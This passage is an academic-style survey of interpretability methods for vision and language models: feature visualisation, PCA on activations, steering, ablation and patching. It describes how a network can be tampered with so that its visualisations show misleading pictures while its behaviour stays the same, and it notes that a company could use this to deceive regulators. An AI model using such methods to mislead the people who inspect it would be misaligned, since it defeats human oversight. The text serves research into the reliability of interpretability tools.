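Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant images. They first did this by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. Unit E is a classifier that Geirhos and colleagues trained to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Three more units complete the circuit of six:

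B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A has the same activation as the feather unit. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and A has the same activation as the doughnut unit. Optimisation starts from random noise, which the classifier also labels synthetic, so the gradient passes only through the doughnut unit and A's picture shows a doughnut.

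They repeated the circuit for every unit in the last layer, replacing each unit's visualisation with that of a different unit. They could also make the visualisation show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter set by hand. With every visualisation in the last layer changed, the network's first guess was correct for 68.744 per cent of ImageNet validation photographs, down from 69.146 per cent. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 88.330 per cent, down from 88.858 per cent. These small losses came from errors by the classifier, which was right on 99.49 per cent of test inputs.

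The other method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that an optimised image usually activates a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added an extra term to the output y of each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50:

ȳ = y + ReLU(conv(x) + b)

where conv(x) is the response of a new filter and b is a negative bias. If no photograph takes the new filter above 10, for example, a bias of −10 keeps the extra term at zero for all of them. An optimised image that takes the filter to 50 adds 40. The new filter combines the unit's original weights with a strong component perpendicular to them, and this component steers the optimisation towards a picture of the attacker's choice. With these silent units in place, all 512 units in the layer had nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change at all.

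Both methods require someone to tamper with the network. A company might do so to mislead a regulator who inspects visualisations, though Geirhos and colleagues concede that this may rarely be plausible. A researcher who studies a network from a trustworthy source has no reason to expect such tampering. But the silent units work because optimisation drives units to activations that photographs never produce. This also happens in ordinary networks, so a visualisation may show behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

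### Visualisations in an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues then checked whether an unmodified InceptionV1 processes visualisations in the same way as photographs. They used the units of the last layer because each is known to stand for one class, such as cats. If the visualisation of the cat unit shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

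For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph and a visualisation of the same class. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their exact sizes. They then rescaled the third similarity using the other two:

(s_visualisation − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

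The value is 1 if the cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza does. The value was around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

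That claim goes somewhat further than the measurement supports. The correlation covers every unit in a layer, including those that respond to the sofa or the grass behind the cat, which a synthetic picture may leave out. A pencil drawing of a cat might also get a low value in the early layers without being misleading. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but they expect more similarity in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, so the low values there are harder to explain by such differences. The check covered only units in the last layer, but a researcher could run a similar one on a principal component, comparing its optimised image with its top photographs in all the earlier layers.

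### What the two extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well anyone can predict activations from extreme images. Suppose a user knows the images with the highest and lowest activations, and both activations. For any other image, the user can guess the midpoint between the two activations and be wrong by at most half the range. No rule for predicting activations from these extremes can guarantee a smaller error. For any such rule, some function has the same extremes but differs from the prediction by at least half the range on some image.

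This remains true if the user knows that the function is a neural network, is a network trained to fit data, or is made of linear pieces. The user cannot even reliably tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The extremes are enough if the function is constant, or if it is linear and takes a single number as input.

With two input numbers, even a linear function escapes. Using t and e for texture and edges again, compare

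f = 0.9t + 0.1e

g = 0.1t + 0.9e

Both functions have their minimum of 0 when t and e are 0, and their maximum of 1 when t and e are 1. The optimised images for f and g would therefore be identical. They would not show which feature matters more to each function, even though f is 0.9 and g is 0.1 for an image with full texture and no edges.

The theorem holds even without tampering, but it describes the worst case, in which the user must make predictions about every possible image, including random noise, from one image at each end. Most researchers look at more images than that and care only about realistic ones. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that pictures will work, but only experiments can show how well they work in practice.

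### Can people predict activations from pictures?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with units of InceptionV1. Each trial showed nine example images from each extreme of a unit's activations and two new photographs to choose between, one from each extreme. The example images were either photographs or synthetic images. Colin and colleagues later used the same layout.

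The ten participants in the first experiment were right in 92 per cent of trials with photographs and 82 per cent with synthetic images. Without examples, they were right close to 50 per cent of the time, the rate for guessing. On trials they got right, they were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment, 23 people were right in 73 per cent of trials with a single strongly activating photograph and 64 per cent with a single synthetic image. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than others. Units hand-picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

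Synthetic images therefore carry information about a unit. Photographs had some advantage because the test images were also photographs, and participants may sometimes have matched the object category instead of the pattern. Borowski and colleagues reply that a test with photographs is fair because people want to understand how networks handle natural images.

The more important limitation here is that the new photographs came from the extremes. With the mixed direction above, people who had seen nine textured patches could pick out a tenth without discovering the edges. A high score therefore shows that people can recognise what lies at the top of a direction, but not that the direction has one meaning.

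### Covering part of the photograph

*Feature Visualization* claims that optimised images separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it, such as a boat from the water around it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, then placed a square on each copy, at the spot where it reduced the activation most in one and least in the other. Participants saw nine example images for the unit and had to choose the copy that activated it more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to a dog's eye rather than its whole face should do well.

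| Example images | Choosing the photograph that activates the unit | Choosing the less damaging square |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| None | About 50% | 60% |

In the second test, people did slightly better with synthetic images than with no examples, but not clearly better than with photographs. A participant who always chose the copy in which the main object remained visible would have scored 63 per cent. Carelessness does not explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the participants.

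The squares were all the same size, and one that covers a dog's eye also covers some of the surrounding fur. A more precise way of editing the photographs might give synthetic images a better chance to prove useful, but this experiment does not support the idea that they reveal causes better than photographs do.

### Larger networks and less extreme images

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks have clearer units, as they might if fewer features have to share a unit. The study repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

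Participants shown photographs as examples were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and no network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for all nine networks. These results are hard to reconcile with Cammarata's report that ordinary architectural improvements made almost every neuron in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret. He used different networks and a different standard, so only a shared test could settle the disagreement.

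For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder. They kept the same example images but chose the two new photographs from slightly less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to the level of guessing when they were synthetic images. With photographs as examples, accuracy was lower still at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy in the original test were not always easy in the harder ones.

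The units may respond to different things at lower activations, which would make the harder test unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues think this unlikely because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. But such a distribution can include responses to two features. In the texture-and-edge example, textured patches score up to 9 and patches with edges up to 8, so the two sets of scores overlap almost completely, and a plot of them need not show a gap.

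Human tests are also expensive. Testing InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore developed a measure of each unit's interpretability that needs no human raters.

### How much of a unit's effect lies at the top?

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect on ResNet-50 comes from its top images and how much comes from lower activations. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's loss and accuracy changed on each validation photograph. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the photographs that activated the unit most.

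| Photographs included, highest activations first | Share of the unit's effect, all layers | Share of the unit's effect, last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% |

A photograph in the top 0.2 per cent has seven to eight times the average effect, but these photographs are too few to account for much of the total. Some automatic methods for describing neurons use at most 15 photographs.

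Setting a unit to zero may exaggerate the importance of ordinary photographs. If later layers are adapted to a moderate activation, a zero disturbs them even when the unit's activation carries no specific information about the photograph. Replacing the activation with its average would avoid this problem. However, Tigges and colleagues found that a language model predicted text almost as well without most of its weak activations. The importance of weak activations evidently varies between networks, so it has to be measured in each one.

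One of Oikarinen and Weng's examples closely resembles the mixed direction above. Neuron 136 in a late layer of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Descriptions based on the top images mention only the snow. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts and choose the weights to predict its activation on all the photographs. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method.

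### Testing a description on all the images

Researchers often ask people whether a description fits a neuron's top images. As Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, explain, this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that the description covers. It does not reveal whether other images that fit the description also activate the neuron. They prefer the correlation over the whole dataset between the activation a and the presence of the concept, c:

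ρ = average of (a − μₐ)(c − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations.

Suppose that texture and edges each appear at full strength in one patch out of a hundred, never in the same patch, and that all other patches score zero. The word "texture" fits every top patch on the mixed direction, but its correlation with the scores across all patches is only 0.74. The description "texture or edges" reaches more than 0.99. Comparing the correlations shows that "texture" is an incomplete name, which someone looking only at the top patches would miss.

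Measuring correlation normally requires people to label tens of thousands of images for each concept. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the study, reduced the labelling needed by showing raters mainly the images that would affect the correlation most, then correcting for the uneven selection. It tested descriptions of 100 neurons in a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. Descriptions from even the best method had an average correlation of only about 0.2.

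Part of the shortfall comes from the measure, since a concept that is either present or absent cannot exactly match a graded activation. Raters also mislabelled about 23 per cent of cases, although the researchers corrected for this statistically. Among the methods compared, two recent ones that used large language models to describe neurons did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focused on the top images and produced overly specific descriptions.

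### The same direction in another dataset

The inputs that score highest on a direction also depend on the set of inputs searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected more than 600,000 sentences from four datasets and recorded one vector per sentence from the last layer of the language model BERT. They looked at the ten sentences that scored highest on single coordinates of this vector and on random directions.

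The top sentences on coordinate 221 from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these lists would have suggested a clear name for the coordinate, but the three names would have had nothing in common.

To measure how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had scored highly or had been drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for coordinates, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions and 14 per cent of the sets drawn at random. Across the four datasets, each coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

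Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how the vectors are arranged. Sentences from each dataset occupy their own region of the space, and nearby sentences tend to be similar. The sentences farthest along a direction within one dataset are therefore likely to come from a few small neighbourhoods, each with its own theme. In that case, the theme comes from the neighbourhood, and the direction may have no general meaning.

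Coordinates unsurprisingly did no better than random directions here, because the vectors come from a layer's output, not from neurons with their own nonlinearity. The warning therefore applies more directly to principal components of such a space than to neurons.

Some meanings carried over between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the score on a coordinate increased. This happened for 27 per cent of word-coordinate pairs in the novels and 23 per cent in the Wikipedia passages. For about 6 per cent of pairs, the frequency moved the same way in both datasets, compared with about 3 per cent expected if the datasets were unrelated.

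In PCA, the choice of data determines both the component and the examples used to name it. A researcher can separate these two effects by computing the component from one dataset, keeping it fixed, and collecting top examples from another. If the name doesn't fit the new examples, it described the first dataset at least as much as the network.

### Getting more out of pictures

Visualisations are still a quick way to form a hypothesis, especially for someone who has no idea what a component represents. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend them for exploring a network, though not for confirming what a unit does. Better visualisations can also correct earlier mistakes. The proposal that the cat-and-car neuron responds to V-shaped outlines came partly from a more realistic method of image synthesis.

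One improvement is to synthesise several images together and reward them for being different. For each image, *Feature Visualization* computes a table G whose entry for neurons i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = sum over positions of (activation of i) × (activation of j)

The table records which neurons are active together anywhere in the image. The optimisation then maximises the usual objective minus the cosine similarities between the tables of different images. On the mixed direction, one image could show texture and score 9, while another could show edges and score only one point lower, which would avoid the penalty for similarity.

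A single image optimised for one neuron seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When the researchers optimised for a diverse set of images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they concluded that the neuron responds mainly to fur. Photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. But optimising for diversity can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes, and may not separate the kinds of object a person would. The diverse images for a ball neuron showed several sorts of ball, but did not divide cleanly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls.

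In our example, photographs from the whole range of scores would show the edges without any synthetic images. But lining them up in order is not enough, because people can follow one feature along the strip and overlook another. It helps to sort the photographs into groups before naming anything.

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this for language models. PRISM, their method, works as follows.

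1. It takes 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top one per cent of a unit's activations, not just the few highest.
2. It converts each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning and sorts the vectors into five clusters with K-means.
3. It gives the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each cluster to a language model, which describes what they share.

The result is five descriptions per unit. If they are very similar, the unit probably has one meaning. In GPT-2 XL, PRISM found that a neuron previously described as possibly monosemantic responded to quantities, periods of time and indefinite articles, among other things.

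To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fitted it. They then calculated how often one of these texts activated the unit more than a random text did. An irrelevant description would score 0.5.

| Units | Best earlier method tested | PRISM, average of five descriptions | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
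| GPT-2 Small, SAE directions | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope, SAE directions | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

For neurons, the best of PRISM's five descriptions was much better than those from earlier methods, but PRISM had five attempts and the earlier methods had one. The averages show that many of its other descriptions were little better than irrelevant. For SAE directions, PRISM did not clearly improve on earlier methods on this measure. Using a fixed number of clusters can also split a single meaning into five, and Kopf and colleagues found that using more clusters improved the best description but worsened the average one.

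PRISM still samples only the top one per cent. For our mixed direction, this would reveal the edges if strongly textured patches were rare, but not if they filled the whole percentile. Adapting the idea to images or principal components would require sampling from further down, and from both ends of each component.

### What a picture alone supports

Suppose the nine photographs with the highest scores on PC5 all show fur, and so does the optimised image. The researcher can then say that, among these photographs, furry patches reach the highest scores on PC5. The researcher can also reasonably propose, as a guess to be tested, that PC5 represents fur.

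The pictures do not support the claim that PC5 responds only to fur, because something else may appear just below the top nine or in another collection of photographs. They also don't show that every furry patch scores highly. They are weak evidence that PC5 responds to fur itself rather than to the animals that usually have it. Photographs of a fur coat on a hanger and a hairless dog would test this better than many more photographs of sheepdogs. To find out whether the network uses PC5, the researcher has to intervene on the activations by ablation or steering.

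## Whether the network uses the directions that PCA finds

Someone who says that PC5 represents fur may be claiming any of these things:

- Activations vary along PC5 from one photograph to another.
- The PC5 score reveals how much fur a photograph shows.
- The network's output depends on the PC5 score.

PCA alone shows only how activations vary. Comparing the scores with labelled photographs can show that fur is readable from PC5, but later layers may not use that information. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that trained classifiers to extract properties such as grammatical category from activations. They urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

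### A direction that the next layer ignores

In a simple example, a layer with two neurons receives a single number x. Its activations are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds them, so the output is |x|.

| x | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | −1.41 | 0.35 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | −0.35 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.35 | 1 |
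| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 2 |

PC1 is (0.71, −0.71) and explains 91 per cent of the variance. Its score is proportional to x, so we could read the input from it exactly, including the sign. Yet changing the PC1 score alone never changes the output. PC2 is (0.71, 0.71) and explains only 9 per cent of the variance, but it completely determines the output.

If an output is a weighted sum of activations, y = w · h, its variance is

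var(y) = λ₁(w · v₁)² + λ₂(w · v₂)² + …

where λ₁ is the variance along component v₁, and so on. A component's contribution therefore depends on its variance and on how strongly the next layer reads it. PCA uses the activations alone, so it has no information about w. In the example w is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to PC1.

The rest of a real network is not a weighted sum, so researchers change the activations and see what happens. For a direction v, the usual changes are

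ablation: h′ = h − ((h − μ) · v) v

steering: h′ = h + αv

patching: h′ = h + ((h* − h) · v) v

This form of ablation sets the score to its average. Steering shifts the score by a chosen amount α. Patching replaces it with the score from another input, whose activation vector is h*. In the example, ablating PC1 does not change any output, while ablating PC2 makes every output 1.5.

For x = 2, ablating PC2 also gives neuron 2 an activation of −0.25, which a ReLU cannot produce. Interventions can put a network into states that never occur in normal use, and its behaviour in those states may be a poor guide to what it normally does.

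### Useful information in low-variance components

An early study of an image classifier found useful information in components with little variance. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) used a ResNet-18 that classified 92.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They ran PCA on the activations after each of its eight blocks of layers, then trained simple classifiers on the scores for the first d components. One classifier chose the class whose average was nearest, another took a vote among the ten most similar training images, and a support vector machine (SVM) looked for flat boundaries between classes.

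In the early blocks, the nearest-average and voting classifiers did not improve beyond about 100 components, and the voting classifier got worse. The SVM kept improving until it had all of them. The low-variance components therefore held information about the class.

From block 5 onwards, all three classifiers reached the network's own accuracy with ten components or fewer. In this half of the network, the components needed for 90 per cent of the accuracy held only 20 to 40 per cent of the variance. Following the common rule of keeping 90 per cent of the variance would therefore have kept much that the classifiers did not need. Harley and colleagues attribute the change at block 5 to neural collapse, in which the activations for each class gather tightly around the class average.

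These results show what can be read from the components. The researchers used their own classifiers, and the ResNet's later layers may not use the same directions. Dey and colleagues tested use more directly by ablating components in AlexNet, but only in progressively larger groups.

### Removing components from an image generator

In *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023), Chefer, Lang and colleagues removed single components from Stable Diffusion, which generates images by gradually removing noise. For each of 188 concepts, such as "nurse", they generated 100 images, ran PCA on the model's internal activations and kept 50 components. Restricting the activations to these components gave images much like the originals. The average similarity, measured with CLIP, a model that compares images, was 83.0, compared with 82.5 for k-means and 80.0 for NMF.

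For four of the concepts, they then removed each of the top five components, one at a time. Most removals had no consistent effect across images. Together, the components preserved much of what the model needed, but most of those tested had no role a person could name.

This was a small check by eye, meant to contrast PCA with the researchers' own method, which describes a concept as a weighted combination of words. Still, a component's name should pass this kind of test. If a component of "nurse" represents the hat, removing it should consistently remove hats from the images.

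### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared PCA with other methods on language models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. In the detection test, a method had to separate passages that contained a concept from passages that did not. Some passages without the concept used a related word in a different sense. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the concept ranks above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

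Steering meant adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model followed an instruction. Another language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Source of the direction | Detection | Steering |
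|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Average with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Trained to detect the concept | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trained to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE | SAE direction with a matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | None: the concept is requested in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |

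PCA ranked tenth of twelve methods on both tests. Wu and colleagues still thought its detection score was impressive for a method that finds its direction without labels.

The covariance matrix helps to explain the weak result. Suppose that half the activation vectors come from text with the concept and half from text without it, and that δ is the difference between the two averages. Then

C = W + ¼ δδᵀ

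where W is the covariance within the two groups. PC1 lies close to δ only if the concept adds more variance than anything else that differs between passages, such as their subject or style. In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues ran PCA only on passages that contained the concept, which removes the δδᵀ term altogether. They report that including the other passages made no significant difference, which suggests that most concepts were too small a source of variance to dominate either way.

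Better detection does not always bring better steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered slightly worse than PCA. Choosing SAE directions with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered steering from 0.165 to 0.157. Overlapping features could explain both results, since such features have different directions for reading and writing.

A low steering score may also reflect how researchers chose the direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs come close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark if a supervised procedure selects and labels their directions. AxBench gave PCA only one candidate per concept, the first component, so PCA might also score higher with a better-chosen direction.

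### Choosing a component with labels

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used labels to choose among 150 components. The study covered seven language models and tested whether a single direction could control the language in which they write. For English and Chinese, Srivastav ran PCA on the activations for thousands of sentences and their translations. For each component, Srivastav then computed Cohen's d, the difference between the two languages' average scores divided by their typical spread:

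d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

The component with the largest absolute value became the language axis for that layer. Its meaning came from the labels, since PCA only produced the candidate components.

In layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering along this axis raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994 in answers that otherwise contained almost none. A random change of the same size gave 0.027. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the share to 0.001, compared with 0.866 for a random change. The effect therefore depended on the direction of the change, not merely on disturbing the activations.

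At matched sizes, the chosen component also steered better than the difference in means. It succeeded in 24.5 per cent of cases towards Chinese and 47.5 per cent towards English, compared with 11.2 and 25.2 per cent for the difference in means. This is the opposite of the order in AxBench. The two results are compatible because language is a large and consistent difference between the sentences, and Srivastav chose the component that best separated the languages.

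Ablation gave a less clear result. In the same model, ablating the axis in early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters near its usual 0.89, but ablating it in layer 24 reduced the share to 0.176. Srivastav interprets the drop as the model falling back on English, not as proof that the axis is the only place where the model represents language. Other directions may carry the same information, in which case removing only this one early on would make little difference.

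On 200 school science questions, moderate steering made Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98 per cent of the time, but it also lowered accuracy from 92 to 80.5 per cent. Most of the loss came from badly formatted answers, since accuracy was 92.5 per cent among the valid ones. Strong steering always produced Chinese but never a valid answer, so a test that measured only the language would have rated it above moderate steering.

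### Swapping scores between inputs

Patching avoids some of these extremes because it uses scores the model produces for real inputs, although the combination of old and new scores may still be unusual. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for interpretability methods built around patching. One of its tasks pairs multiple-choice questions, such as one about the colour of a brown box, with variants that, for example, list the answers in a different order. If certain directions represent the position of the correct answer, patching in their scores from a variant should change the model's answer accordingly.

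The supervised method DAS performed best. SAE directions were no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vector, and on some tasks they did worse than principal components. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark, in which PCA and SAEs scored nearly the same. Both averaged 32 on one variable. On another, PCA averaged 37, SAEs 38 and DAS 54. In Shafran and colleagues' comparison, PCA did clearly better than SAEs on multiple-choice questions.

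PCA looks more competitive here than in AxBench partly because a method can select several components for one variable. As with the AlexNet ablations, a good score is then evidence for the subspace that the components span, but individual components may still mix several features.

### A subspace that steers and components that are hard to name

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a useful subspace with mixed components. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. The researchers wrote 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts in which a user suggests an answer. Both prompts in a pair end with "Answer: (A)", but option A is the user's suggestion in one prompt and the answer the model gives without any suggestion in the other.

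The analysis subtracted one activation vector in each pair from the other, centred the differences and kept the first 100 or 150 principal components. Centring removes the average difference, which is the vector the difference-in-means method would use, so the components describe how individual pairs differ from the average.

Chen and colleagues steered a model by multiplying the part of the activation inside this subspace by β² and the rest by β. Values of β above 1 generally made answers more honest, and values below 1 made them more sycophantic. Across three models and three datasets, the largest shifts averaged 15.4 percentage points in each direction, compared with 8.7 for four other methods. The effect also followed β closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.92.

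Chen and colleagues then converted the top ten components into scores for words. The positive ends gave high scores to words such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "fact". The negative ends gave high scores to words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "sure", but also to fragments of computer code such as "MockMvc". They conclude that the subspace contains noise as well as information about sycophancy. But the code fragments might come from the way they read the components, because later layers still process these directions before the model outputs a word.

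Successful steering cannot confirm the labels given to the two ends of a component, because multiplying by β² does not push activations towards either end. Reversing the sign of a component or rotating the axes within the subspace would leave the intervention unchanged. The components were also not sufficient by themselves, since keeping only the part of the activation inside the subspace reduced the rank correlation to −0.21. Removing that part reduced it to 0.18. None of the ablations replaced the subspace with a random one of the same size, so it is unclear how much these particular directions matter.

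### A leading component with a name

The best case for naming a single principal component comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies the characters that a language model can adopt, including its default, the helpful Assistant.

1. They told three models to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each character.
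2. Another model judged how fully each answer was in character, and they discarded those that were not.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one or two vectors per character.
4. They ran PCA on these vectors.

Step 3 removes much of the variation unrelated to the question, as Aubry and Russell's averages over viewpoints do. PC1 had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and figures such as bards and ghosts at the other. The characters' positions on PC1 correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The default Assistant lay close to one end of PC1 and nearer the middle of the next nine components. Lu and colleagues therefore proposed that PC1 measures similarity to the Assistant.

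They were less sure about the other components. In two of the models, but not in Gemma, PC2 seemed to run from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals. They put a question mark after their name for PC3 in all three models.

In the steering tests, the steering direction was the default Assistant's average activation minus the average over the characters. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity completely, and steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Steering along PC1 itself worked equally well.

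This supports the name much better than a list of characters could. But PC1 summarises variation among the characters on a list that the researchers developed with a language model. A list of only office workers could have a quite different PC1. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of averages for other models, because their PC1 might not correspond to the Assistant.

The name may also be too narrow, because the direction may combine identity with tone. Consultants and reviewers resemble the Assistant but are also sober, while bards and ghosts are both unlike it and dramatic. This combination would help explain the theatrical style at high steering strengths.

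### Structure in the data or in the model

The inputs alone can make a component stable, readable and easy to name. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help to describe how activation vectors are distributed, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

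In one of the essay's examples, a model receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve in the data. The model treats them as independent and doesn't use the curve. The curve will still appear in the model's activations, because the activations are transformations of the inputs. Someone who studies them may wrongly conclude that the model has learned the relationship. Some of the wave-shaped components that PCA finds in smooth data arise in a similar way.

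In another example, the inputs are red and blue squares and circles. Later layers might use colour and shape separately, or they might have a circuit specifically for red squares. The activation vectors could be identical in both cases, so no method that uses only those vectors can determine which computation the later layers perform. PCA might return a colour component and a shape component, while an SAE might return a direction for each of the four combinations, and both would describe the layer accurately.

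The essay also considers a layer of ten neurons whose activations the next layer combines to approximate x². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space affects the next layer, and PCA is not designed to find it. The example with |x| is a smaller version of this problem.

One remedy is to use gradients. For an output y, let g list how much y changes when each activation rises slightly. Averaging ggᵀ over many inputs gives a matrix like the covariance matrix, and its leading eigenvectors are the directions along which small changes affect y most. In the |x| example, g is (1, 1) for every input, so this method finds PC2, even though PC2 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance. A reader of the essay reports that PCA on gradients also recovers the right direction in the x² example.

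Gradients are limited because they depend on which output the researcher chooses. They also describe only small changes, so they can miss a neuron that is off but would switch on after a larger change. Activations may hardly vary along a direction with a large gradient, in which case that direction explains little about why the network treats two inputs differently. The essay mentions methods that combine activations with gradients. A contributor to Apollo Research's project on decomposing weights found that a related kind of training was brittle.

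Another option is to fit directions to several layers at once, for example by predicting a layer's output from its input. This uses more information about the computation, but it doesn't necessarily remove structure that comes from the data. If a layer only rotates the curve in the example above, the curve will appear in both the layer's input and its output. The essay accepts this objection.

Another proposal is to decompose the network's weights directly into simple parts. The weights determine everything the network can do, including computations that a particular dataset does not reveal. But a network has far more weights than a layer has activations, and researchers still need examples to connect the parts with anything a person would recognise.

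Several readers thought the essay's title was too strong, since a researcher can find directions in activations first and then test them. A direction that reflects only the data should have little effect when someone changes it. The reply was that such tests give some evidence about whether a direction matters, but cannot distinguish the model's own feature from another direction close to it. For the Assistant Axis, for example, the difference of averages and PC1 had a cosine of at least 0.71 in the middle layers, so they could be as much as 45 degrees apart, yet both worked in such tests.

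### Why successful steering does not establish a single meaning

Suppose that a component v combines a direction for Chinese with a perpendicular direction for formality:

v = 0.8 (Chinese) + 0.6 (formality)

Steering along v with α = 5 adds four units of Chinese and three of formality. If the researcher only counts Chinese characters, the test succeeds and the researcher misses the change in formality. The usual control, a random direction of the same size, would contain very little of either feature, so it would not reveal the problem. The researcher would have good evidence that v affects the language of the answer, but no evidence that it affects nothing else. The same caution applies to steering single neurons.

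Ablation has the same weakness, because removing v removes part of both features. A graded response to α does not distinguish the features either, because both increase with α.

Patching can also succeed along a direction that the network does not use. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs but the next layer ignores it. A second coordinate is always 0, although the next layer would respond if it changed. Now take v = (0.71, 0.71) and patch the dog's score into the cat's activation vector:

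(1, 0) → (0, −1)

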